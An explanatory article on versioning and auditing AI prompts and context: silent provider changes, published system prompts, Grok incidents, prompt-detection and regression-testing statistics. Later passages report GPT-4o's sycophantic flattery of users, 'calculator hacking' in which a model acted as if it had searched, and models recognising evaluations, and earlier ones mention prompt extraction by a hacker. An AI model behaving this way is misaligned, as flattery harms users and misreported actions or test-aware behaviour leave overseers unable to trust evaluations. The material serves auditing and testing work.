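A provider that promises not to change a model's weights can still change the software that serves it. Anthropic says its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change under a fixed model name, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. Anthropic also promises to keep the model's "configuration" fixed, but the boundary between configuration and sampling logic is unclear.

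OpenAI's changelog lists several changes made without changing the model's name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired their understanding of images, and recommended that affected developers rerun their evaluations. It had made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster by changing the software that runs the model, and said the weights were unchanged. Developers could learn of these changes from the changelog, but a log of model names would not record them.

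For a time, OpenAI's API returned an identifier meant to help developers detect such changes, the system_fingerprint. OpenAI said it identified the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings, and was for use with a seed, a number that makes the random choice of tokens more repeatable. It was unreliable in practice. In a forum thread, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported two different fingerprints in four trials of the same model, so a new value did not necessarily mean an update. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warned that outputs could still vary when the seed and fingerprint stayed the same. OpenAI's *Chat* reference now marks the field as deprecated, which makes it a poor basis for new monitoring.

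Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. The gpt-realtime-mini snapshot from October 2025 shut down on 23 July 2026, about six months after the undated name had switched to a newer snapshot. After a snapshot shuts down, a deployer can still read the old records but can't replay them on the model that produced them, so it has to collect any comparison outputs beforehand.

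Moving to a new model can also change settings. GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort by default, but GPT-5.1 used none. A deployer who had left the setting blank would have changed the reasoning effort along with the model just by editing the model name. Writing out every setting in the manifest avoids this.

### How prompts change in real projects

Public code repositories show how developers maintain prompts when nobody requires a manifest. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python projects on GitHub. Developers mostly added instructions or modified existing ones. Only 204 of the 931 commits (saved sets of edits) involved, or 21.9 percent, mentioned the prompt change in their message. Most of those messages contained little more than "Update prompts", and just 62, or 6.7 percent of all the commits, gave specifics. Some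 messages may have omitted the prompt change because the commit was mainly about something else, as about 60 percent of the commits added features to the software. Such messages don't help an investigator who finds the changed line months later and wants to know what it was for.

Some of the edits also introduced contradictions into the prompts. The researchers confirmed 15 such cases, including one prompt that specified code in chunks of 150 lines and then "the next 400 lines".

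Coding agents read a newer kind of prompt when they start work, an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md kept in the project's repository. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files in 1,925 repositories. Between 59 and 67 percent, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit. The median gap between commits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex files and three days for GitHub Copilot's. In a sample of 100 later commits, 92 changed the substance of the instructions, so most of the resulting hash changes would reflect more than tidying. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear pattern in the timing of such edits, most of which adjusted existing instructions.

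A larger and more recent census suggests that editing is now the norm. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found root instruction files in 26.3 percent of them. Developers or their tools had edited 81.8 percent of these instruction sets since creating them. Tools, including coding agents, make some of these edits, so a team can end up with a new context version that none of its members wrote. The development server for Next.js, a web framework, had inserted its own block of text in 44 projects. Of the 106,279 commits that changed the files, 24.5 percent had a mark showing that an agent was involved, and the true share is probably higher because not every agent leaves one.

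Zarzycki found that 74 percent of the instructions in the files came with no reason. Git preserves every old wording, but the reason for a change is lost unless somebody writes it down, so the charity would do well to require a sentence of explanation with each new manifest.

### Changed hashes and changed behaviour

A new value of v shows that a listed component changed, but not whether the assistant behaves differently or how large the change was. Correcting a typo alters the hash as thoroughly as deleting a safety rule. Tafreshipour and colleagues could run before-and-after tests in only 7 of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes. The model's responses changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but the hash would have changed in all of them.

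An unchanged v shows only that the components on the list have not changed, and for the charity those make up most of cᴰ. The provider's additions (cᴾ), the weights behind an alias (θ) and the serving stack (s) can all change while v stays the same. A deployer who sent images to GPT-6 Sol on 24 and 26 September could have had identical manifests on both days while the model interpreted the images differently.

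An outside auditor usually has no manifest, but some providers publish their prompts, which an auditor can hash. If the charity published v every day, outsiders could detect changes to its setup without reading its prompt, but they would need a tamper-evident log to be sure that it had not later altered the published values.

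## Published system prompts as a record of changes

An auditor can version a published system prompt the same way the charity versions its own. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date. For *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), he split the archive into a file for each model and gave each version a Git commit with a matching date, so anyone can now list the changes with one command.

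According to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had a much longer section on child safety than its predecessor's and new instructions to keep answers short. It also told the model not to give specific diet or exercise figures to anyone who shows signs of disordered eating. It no longer banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

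By September the ban was in the prompt for another model, Fable 5.1, along with a long new rule against reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books. A user whose assistant suddenly refused to quote a modern poem could look up the rule and see that it exempts songs and poems first published before 1929. But the archive doesn't include reasons for edits. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison suspects a link to a lawsuit that two music publishers had brought against Anthropic a few days earlier.

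### What providers publish and what they leave out

Anthropic's dated list of prompts, *System Prompts*, had 29 entries for 17 models in July 2026. Twelve of these were revisions after a model's launch, the latest on 18 January 2026. Every model from the 4.6 generation onwards had a single entry. Anthropic explained that each of these models is a fixed snapshot, but the chat app's prompt can still be changed while the model stays fixed. Outsiders can't tell from the list whether Anthropic stopped editing prompts between launches or stopped listing the edits.

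Since February 2026, every prompt change on that list has coincided with a change of weights. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared extracted copies of the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 prompt allowed bullet points only when a user asked for them or when they were essential for clarity, while the Fable 5.1 prompt allows them where they help. If Claude used more bullet points in September, the cause could plausibly be the new wording, the new model or both.

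The archive can also change after publication. The July list has three entries for Claude Haiku 4.5, including one from 19 November 2025. After Anthropic moved each model to its own page, Willison said the Haiku page contained the original October prompt and a January update. He may have left out the November version, or Anthropic may have removed it. An auditor who keeps a copy of every page can check whether a version was removed.

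The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) is the most recent comparison across companies and covers eight developers as of November 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their main products. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to do so, which overlooks xAI's repository but is consistent with the institute's finding that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not publish theirs.

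| Company | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for Claude's chat apps | Versions for other chats, including all those with web search on; tool definitions; prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| xAI | Templates for Grok 4, Grok 3, the Grok bot on X and the Grok Explain feature; text that xAI adds to API requests | The text that fills the templates' gaps for each user; the prompts for Grok's personas |
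| OpenAI | The Model Spec | The system prompts themselves |
| Google, Meta | Nothing for their frontier systems | The system prompts themselves |

Anthropic acknowledges on its page *System prompts* that the published version applies to "some chats with web search turned off". To test the product that the text describes, an auditor therefore has to switch off web search, and even then can't be sure of getting that version.

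Claude Fable 5.2 gives a rough idea of how much prompt text goes unpublished. On the day of its release in November 2026, a hacker known as Pliny posted a prompt and tool definitions extracted from Claude Code. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report, put their length at 953,659 characters, 30 times that of the 31,881-character prompt Anthropic published that day. Definitions of 128 tools made up about 330,000 of the extracted characters.

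The ratio overstates what Anthropic withholds from users of the chat apps, because Claude Code is a different product. The harness also probably loads much of the extracted text only when a task requires it, since at four characters to a token the full text would fill almost a quarter of the model's million-token window. The published prompt for Opus 4.7 mentions a tool that searches for other tools the harness has not yet loaded.

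xAI's repository has one feature that matters to deployers. It includes the prefixes that xAI inserts into requests sent through its API, which are part of cᴾ, the provider's additions. A deployer that uses Grok could track those prefixes in its own manifest. The files are templates, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes, so a reader can see where the software inserts text but not what it inserts for a given user.

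OpenAI publishes commitments about its system prompts but keeps their wording private. In its *Model Spec* (2025), it promises further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways, for instance through system messages. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compares that edition with the October 2026 edition and finds this group of principles unchanged. OpenAI also promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Outsiders cannot check either promise without seeing the prompts, and OpenAI alone decides which changes count as significant.

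### Three Grok incidents in 2025

xAI had no public repository during the first two incidents of 2025, and had one by the third.

In February, Grok temporarily refused to use sources that accuse Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction by reading the system prompt, which Grok would reveal. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation, according to The Verge's report *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump 'spread misinformation'*. xAI removed the instruction after users complained. It is unclear exactly how long the instruction was live, because there was no official archive to date the edit. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". That policy helped users identify the cause, since xAI had not trained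 or instructed Grok to hide its prompt.

Early on 14 May, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt again, and the Grok bot on X began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even in reply to posts about other subjects. Users noticed the same day, and the replies stopped within about a day. In a statement that The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates to 16 May, xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process.

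xAI then put its prompts on GitHub, too late to help anyone investigate this case. A repository that opens on the 16th doesn't show what the prompt contained on the 14th. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI at first left open whether the same edit was responsible.

On 8 July, when the repository already existed, Grok's bot posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, which users of X saw at once. xAI later explained that a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had given the bot unwanted instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". As Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that line appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

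The repository contained a similar line, added shortly before, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July. Anyone who relied on the repository would have blamed the published line and missed the instructions that xAI identified. xAI's staff updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to update it automatically with every deployment.

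Publication worked better for the repairs, because outsiders could read their exact wording and test whether they worked. Another problem that month was that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its opinion. xAI announced a new system prompt on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This time the edits appeared as commits. In one, xAI told Grok to provide its own reasoned perspective. In another, which Willison connected to Grok giving its surname as Hitler, xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction.

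The May and July changes produced posts so strange that users noticed them without needing an archive of prompts. An archive would be more useful for detecting a subtler edit, such as one that made answers about a company slightly more favorable, but only if the archive were complete.

### Testing whether the published prompt is in use

The simplest way for outsiders to check a published prompt is to ask the product for its instructions and compare the answer with the published text. However, the model may garble the wording or repeat a published prompt it found online. When users tried to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, Willison noted that it might have searched the web and returned the published prompt of ordinary Grok 4. In that case, a match would not show what instructions Heavy received. An auditor should turn off web search where possible and repeat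 the request in several new conversations, because invented text tends to vary between attempts.

Asking a model about a particular feature can reveal omissions in its published prompt. Fable 5's published prompt mentioned a tool that let Claude end an abusive conversation, but Fable 5.1's doesn't. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model still described two situations in which it would use it. The description most likely came from an unpublished tool definition, although the model might have learned the rules in training.

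A distinctive passage in a published prompt also offers a quick way to check whether the deployed model was given that passage. Fable 5.1's prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got the axolotl, in nearly the same words as the example. The model was very unlikely to produce that response independently, so it had almost certainly been given the passage. The test covers only that passage and can't show whether Anthropic left other lines out of the published prompt.

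Some prompts can be read in the software that a company sends to its users. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for several personas, including a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". The Future of Life Institute's later list of the repository's contents includes none of these instructions. xAI has since open-sourced its Grok coding agent, and Willison explored the code in 2026. Reading such code, like intercepting a coding agent's requests, reveals only what the client sends.

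A statistical test can check whether a product uses a given system prompt without seeing the product's own prompt. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova et al., 2025) describes one such test, called Prompt Detective. The tester sends a set of questions to the product many times, then sends the same questions to the same model with the candidate prompt. Software converts every answer into an embedding, averages the embeddings in each group and measures how similar the two averages are.

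Even two groups produced with the same prompt will differ a little. To find out how much difference chance alone would produce, the software pools the answers to each question, reassigns them to the two groups at random and measures the similarity again. It repeats this B times. If k of the shuffled groupings are at least as dissimilar as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If 11 of 999 shuffles are at least as dissimilar, p is 0.012. A tester using the common threshold of 0.05 would conclude that the product was not running the candidate prompt under the same conditions. At that threshold, the test would wrongly reject a correct prompt about 5 percent of the time. Levin and colleagues found that even minor changes to a system prompt produced distinguishable answers, which suggests how far a short edit can shift a model's behaviour. In a commercial example, a line in Claude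 Code's prompt limiting the length of replies contributed to that product's decline in early 2026.

The test assumes that the two groups differ only in the system prompt, which is hard to arrange for a company's chat app. An auditor can send Claude's published prompt through Anthropic's API, but doesn't have the app's exact tool definitions, memory or sampling settings. With enough answers, the test will probably find a difference even if the published prompt is accurate, because the rest of the context differs. The method suits a deployer's simple chatbot better, provided the tester knows which model it runs on and can access that model.

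A result of "no difference" also depends on which questions the auditor asks. Suppose an edit affects one question in a thousand, as an instruction about two politicians might. A random set of 50 questions has a 5 percent chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and repeating the same 50 questions doesn't improve the odds. The auditor has to guess which topics someone might have tampered with and ask about those. To prove which prompt a server used, the auditor would need cryptographic evidence from the server.

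### Why some providers keep prompts private

Providers' main argument for keeping system prompts secret is that publishing them would make misuse easier. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, cites security and misuse as reasons OpenAI's system instructions are not public. When Anthropic began publishing its system prompts, some in the industry warned that attackers could exploit them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. Someone who knows a rule's exact wording can look for requests it fails to cover.

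Keeping a system prompt secret delays skilled attackers only briefly. Pliny posted the Claude Code prompt for Fable 5.2 within about two and a half hours of the launch. Secrecy hurts ordinary users and auditors most, because they can't tell whether a leaked copy is accurate or current.

OpenAI argues more convincingly in its Model Spec that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information may itself contain some of that information. This justifies withholding passages that contain such information, but not a rule about bullet points or a politician. A provider could publish the rest and mark each gap with the date the withheld passage last changed, so that auditors would know about the change even if they couldn't read the passage.

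Whether publication is automatic matters as much as how much the provider publishes. An employee who changes a system prompt without review, as happened at xAI in May 2025, is unlikely to copy the change into a public repository by hand. If the deployment software published every prompt as it went live, the change would appear there anyway.

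## Regression tests on context, and how many runs they need

A manifest or a published prompt shows that the wording changed, but finding out whether the answers got worse requires running the system and grading its replies. A context regression test does this with a fixed set of cases, before and after a change. In ordinary software, a case that used to pass and now fails usually means that somebody broke something. A language model can also fail a case by chance, so the charity needs to run its test many times, often far more than it would guess.

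### From a set of cases to a decision

The charity first chooses its test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen set that covers the product's core work and the failures its owners have already seen. For the charity, that means common questions about rent and childcare, questions the assistant should decline, attempts to make it promise an award, and the visitor whose weekly pay went into the calculator as a monthly figure. Each case stores the earlier messages, retrieved passages and tool results along with the question, so that adding a leaflet to the search index can't affect a test of the prompt. A few cases should run the real search instead, to test the index.

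The software then sends every case to the model with both the old and new context, usually several times each. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a regression-testing method for AI agents, cites work by Raji and colleagues that found single runs unreliable.

The charity then has to grade the replies. A program can check whether the calculator received £260 a week, but the charity needs a person or a second model with written criteria to judge whether a reply explains the rules correctly. *Risk-based test framework* advises testers to look for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, rather than demand identical text. A grading model can also change silently, so the charity can keep some old replies and grade them again with each test. If their marks fall, the grader has changed.

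The best-known early study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), had a problem at this step. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that an online judge accepted as written had fallen from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had started to add marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the judge rejected them. Many readers took the drop to mean that GPT-4 was getting worse, but with the extra text removed, the June version scored 70 percent and the March version still scored 52.

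The study's arithmetic test had a related fault. Its first version asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The score fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model that always answers "not prime" would fail every case, so such a test can't distinguish lost ability from a switch in the model's default answer. After Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, the scores became 84 and 51 percent. The formatting change still mattered to deployers whose software ran the replies unedited, so a good test grades format and correctness separately.

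Finally, the charity needs a rule for deciding whether to release the new prompt, preferably written before it sees the results. Some failures, such as promising a visitor an award, should block a release outright. If 300 runs produce no such promise, the charity can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent (3 divided by the number of runs). For the overall score, it can choose the largest drop it would accept and release the new prompt only if the results rule out a bigger one. "No significant difference" is too weak a standard because, with 50 runs per version and a pass rate near 80 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points either way.

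### After an edit and on a schedule

*Risk-based test framework* lists the events that should start a test run: a new provider or model version, an edit to the prompt or the retrieval ranking, and a major update to the documents. The deployer knows about all of these events, but if a provider changes something without telling anyone, only a scheduled test can catch it. For instance, OpenAI's September fix to GPT-6 Sol's image handling would have shown up in a nightly test that included images.

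After an edit, the charity should run the old and new contexts alternately within the same hour. If it compared Thursday's results for the new prompt with Monday's for the old one, it might blame its edit for a change the provider made on Wednesday. Scheduled tests keep the context version, v, the same, so a shift in their results points to something the manifest doesn't cover.

A deployer can also take the model out of a test. *Chronicle* (2026) deals with agent failures, which often involve a long series of model and tool calls that rarely recurs on a rerun. Its method turns an incident into a permanent test by playing back recorded results at most steps and running new code at a few chosen ones. On six recorded failures, playing back every step reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling the model. The tests that ran new code at some steps flagged every incident when the fix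 was missing and accepted harmless edits. They also caught deliberately broken versions of the fix that full playback missed.

Six failures is a small sample, but the method suits testing edits to the harness, where engineers want to remove the model's randomness. It can't detect a provider's change to the model, because the model's answers come from a recording.

Many tools leave the comparison between versions to the user. *AgentAssay* notes that deepeval and promptfoo score outputs at one point in time but have no formal method for detecting a regression. Another tool, agentrial, runs an agent repeatedly and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap between two pass rates at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed.

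### How many runs a small drop takes

Suppose the charity's assistant passes 80 percent of its cases and an edit lowers this to 77 percent, roughly the size of drop that Anthropic traced to one line of Claude Code's prompt in early 2026. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, the number of runs needed for each version is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values express how often the tester is willing to be wrong. With z₁ = 1.96, an unchanged system triggers a false alarm 5 percent of the time, counting apparent rises as well as falls. With z₂ = 0.84, the test detects a real drop of this size 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The first factor is then 7.85, and

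n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

At 2,140 input tokens per run, as in the sample record, that is 6.3 million tokens per version. Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, because the drop is squared in the denominator. Large faults take few runs to find. When "weekly" became "monthly" in the calculator's definition, nearly every case that used the calculator would have failed, so ten runs would have been plenty.

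| True change in pass rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 |
| 80% to 77%, same cases compared in pairs | 870 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

The fourth row needs fewer runs because the tester gives both versions the same cases and looks only at those whose result flips. If a share f of the cases flips and the pass rate falls by d, the tester needs about 7.85 × f / d² pairs. With 10 percent of cases flipping, that is about 870 pairs, of which about 57 would go from pass to fail and 30 from fail to pass.

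Pairing helps only if most cases pass or fail consistently. If every case had the same 80 percent chance of passing, and the edit lowered it to 77, about 34 percent of cases would flip between pass and fail by chance, and the tester would again need 2,940 cases. The charity can measure its own flip rate by running the old version twice on the same cases.

Repeating the same cases can't fully replace writing new ones. If three-quarters of the variation in results comes from differences in question difficulty, running 100 questions 30 times each estimates the assistant's pass rate among all visitors with a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 0.7 points for 3,000 different questions run once each. Repeated runs are still useful for detecting whether the system has changed on those 100 questions, which is often the purpose of a scheduled test.

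Grading errors also increase the number of runs needed. If the grader marks 10 percent of good replies as bad and 10 percent of bad ones as good, a true fall from 80 to 77 percent good replies appears as a fall from 74 to 71.6 percent. The tester then needs about 5,400 runs per version instead of 2,940.

A change that affects only some visitors is much harder to detect in the overall pass rate. If an edit lowers the pass rate on disability benefit questions from 80 to 60 percent, and those questions make up 5 percent of requests, the overall rate falls by one percentage point. Detecting that drop takes about 25,600 runs per version, whereas the charity would need only 79 runs per version if it tested disability questions separately.

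The charity doesn't know in advance which topic will suffer, so it might divide its cases into 20 topics and test each. With each test at the 5 percent level, an unchanged system would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the level to 0.25 percent per topic brings the overall risk back to about 5 percent and raises the requirement to about 150 runs per topic, or 3,000 in all. That is still less than an eighth of 25,600, but this reduction depends on the damage falling within one of the chosen topics.

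*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), by Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner, examined how prompts for detecting toxic comments fared when providers updated the models behind their APIs. It proposed testing by "slices", groups of related cases on which a model should do about equally well. As *CASPER* (2026) summarises the argument, a single failed case is too noisy to count as a regression and a score over all cases is too coarse. *CASPER* automates testing by slices, so deployers don't have to rely on guesswork about topics.

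Newer models can also be worse at particular things. *ReCatcher* (2025), which compared models on writing Python code, found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and that GPT-4o-mini had regressed in how fast its code ran. A deployer that checked only whether the code was correct would have missed the slowdown.

### Removing one line at a time

A regression test on a whole prompt can show that the new version is worse, but not which line made it worse. In line-by-line ablation, the tester removes one line, runs all the cases, puts the line back and removes the next. If the score rises when a line is missing, that line was lowering the score.

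For a prompt of 30 lines, this means 31 versions. At 2,940 runs each, the total is 91,140, or still about 27,000 with paired cases. At the 5 percent level, one or two of the 30 lines will appear to matter by chance, so the tester should repeat any striking result with fresh runs.

Statisticians who plan industrial experiments use a design that needs fewer runs. Applied to a prompt, it would remove a random half of the lines in each run. The tester can then compare all the runs that contained line 7 with all those that lacked it, and do the same for every other line using the same data. About 5,880 runs would be enough to estimate the effect of each of the 30 lines roughly as precisely as a comparison of two whole prompts estimates the effect of one line. However, the model is never tested on the full prompt it will use in deployment, and a line may have a different effect when half of the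 others are missing.

Removing one line at a time can mislead a tester when lines interact. If two lines both ask for short replies, removing either one may change nothing, but a deployer who concluded that both were useless and deleted them would get longer replies. Two lines can also cause harm only when both are present. Testing every pair of 30 lines would take 435 more versions, so in practice testers try the pairs that look related.

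### Testing every hour without constant false alarms

A test that runs every hour at the 5 percent level will produce about 438 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.05) on a system that never changes. Engineers who get more than one a day will soon ignore them. Pooling all the results so far and retesting each hour also leads to false alarms, because random variation will eventually push the pooled result over the threshold.

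Sequential tests are designed for checking data repeatedly. In one kind, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and keeps betting that the system has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair and the gambler's wealth has no tendency to grow. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The charity can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every reply, for as long as it likes, and raise the alarm at £20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent.

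In a paired test, the gambler can bet on the flips. When nothing has changed, a case is as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. Suppose the gambler stakes 30 percent of the money on pass-to-fail each time, so the money is multiplied by 1.3 after a win and 0.7 after a loss. If 65 percent of flips are pass-to-fail, as in the earlier example, the £1 will reach £20 after about 70 flips on average, or 700 pairs, compared with 870 pairs for the fixed test.

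But a long quiet period makes this gambler slow to detect a change. After 100 flips on an unchanged system, the £1 has typically shrunk to about a penny, and the gambler must win back the loss before raising the alarm. CUSUM, a method that agentrial also includes, avoids this delay by resetting the running total whenever it falls below its starting point. Its guarantee is weaker because false alarms will recur, though the tester can choose the average time between them by setting the threshold.

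Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test for a company watching its own model or a regulator with only API access. The tester chooses a behaviour and a function that scores it from 0 to 1, such as a toxicity classifier. Each prompt goes to both the original model and the current one. If b and b′ are the scores of the two replies, the gambler's wealth W changes as follows:

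Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

φ is a small neural network that learns from the earlier prompts how best to bet. The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference between the two sets of scores that the tester is willing to ignore. Dividing by exp(ε) acts as a fee on every round, which makes betting on smaller differences unprofitable. At ε = 0 the test looks for any change in the scores at all.

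Richter and colleagues tested the strict version on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten altered copies. For Llama 3, the test detected the copies closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for copies that differed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent over 4,000 prompts.

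Richter and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, such as describing code in words, and checked whether its toxicity had changed. When they set the tolerance to the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings (ε ≈ 0.0038), the test needed fewer prompts to detect the models that had changed more. At low tolerances, it detected all five retrained models in every trial of 4,000 prompts. Detections mostly stopped once the tolerance exceeded a model's true difference. One of these five models changed the most, even more than another model in the study that had been deliberately trained to refuse less.

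One translation test compared Llama 3 with a much better translator and set the tolerance to the difference made by adding examples to the prompt. The test detected the new model in nearly every trial after only 100 prompts. It flagged the new model even though the translations had improved, because tests of this kind flag any change, good or bad.

A few hundred prompts were enough, far fewer than 2,940, partly because the test uses a graded score instead of pass or fail and partly because the changes were large. The toxicity prompts also came from a collection made to draw out toxic replies, so they targeted the behaviour that had changed. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as a backdoor, which affects only inputs with a certain trigger. The test also needs a behaviour that someone can score, and nobody yet has a reliable scoring function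 for deception.

To detect silent changes with the test, outsiders also need a stock of replies saved before the provider replaced the model. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if they use each reply in no more than one comparison.

### A behaviour that nobody tested

Running the tests more times won't detect a change in behaviour that none of the cases covers. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

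According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

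The A/B test was a poor check on this fault, because people often give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training for this update. Its early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Testing the parts of an update separately can miss such combined effects, as can removing the lines of a prompt one at a time.

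In response to complaints and internal signals, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Within a week, a user could have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not actively announced it.

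OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to treat it as a reason to block a launch, even when other measurements look good. That protects against the same fault recurring, but to find unforeseen faults, testers need cases that nobody designed.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have since tried using real conversations for this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Software then searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how common the known kinds would be after release. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the method would have revealed "calculator hacking", where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving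 as if it had searched for something.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. In the worst miss, it predicted 1.7 instances of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, so deployers have a reason to run their tests through the same harness that serves their users.

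### When the model recognises the test

Real conversations also have the advantage that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made the tests recognisable. Redaction can make a real conversation look artificial too. A visitor wouldn't write "[amount] an hour", so it is better for the charity to insert an invented wage.

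Newer models also consider whether they are being tested when nobody has asked them. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's own post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

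A model can show signs of test awareness and still behave as usual. Anthropic looked for a link between the two in its audit of Mythos 5.2. A judge found that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models (Cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

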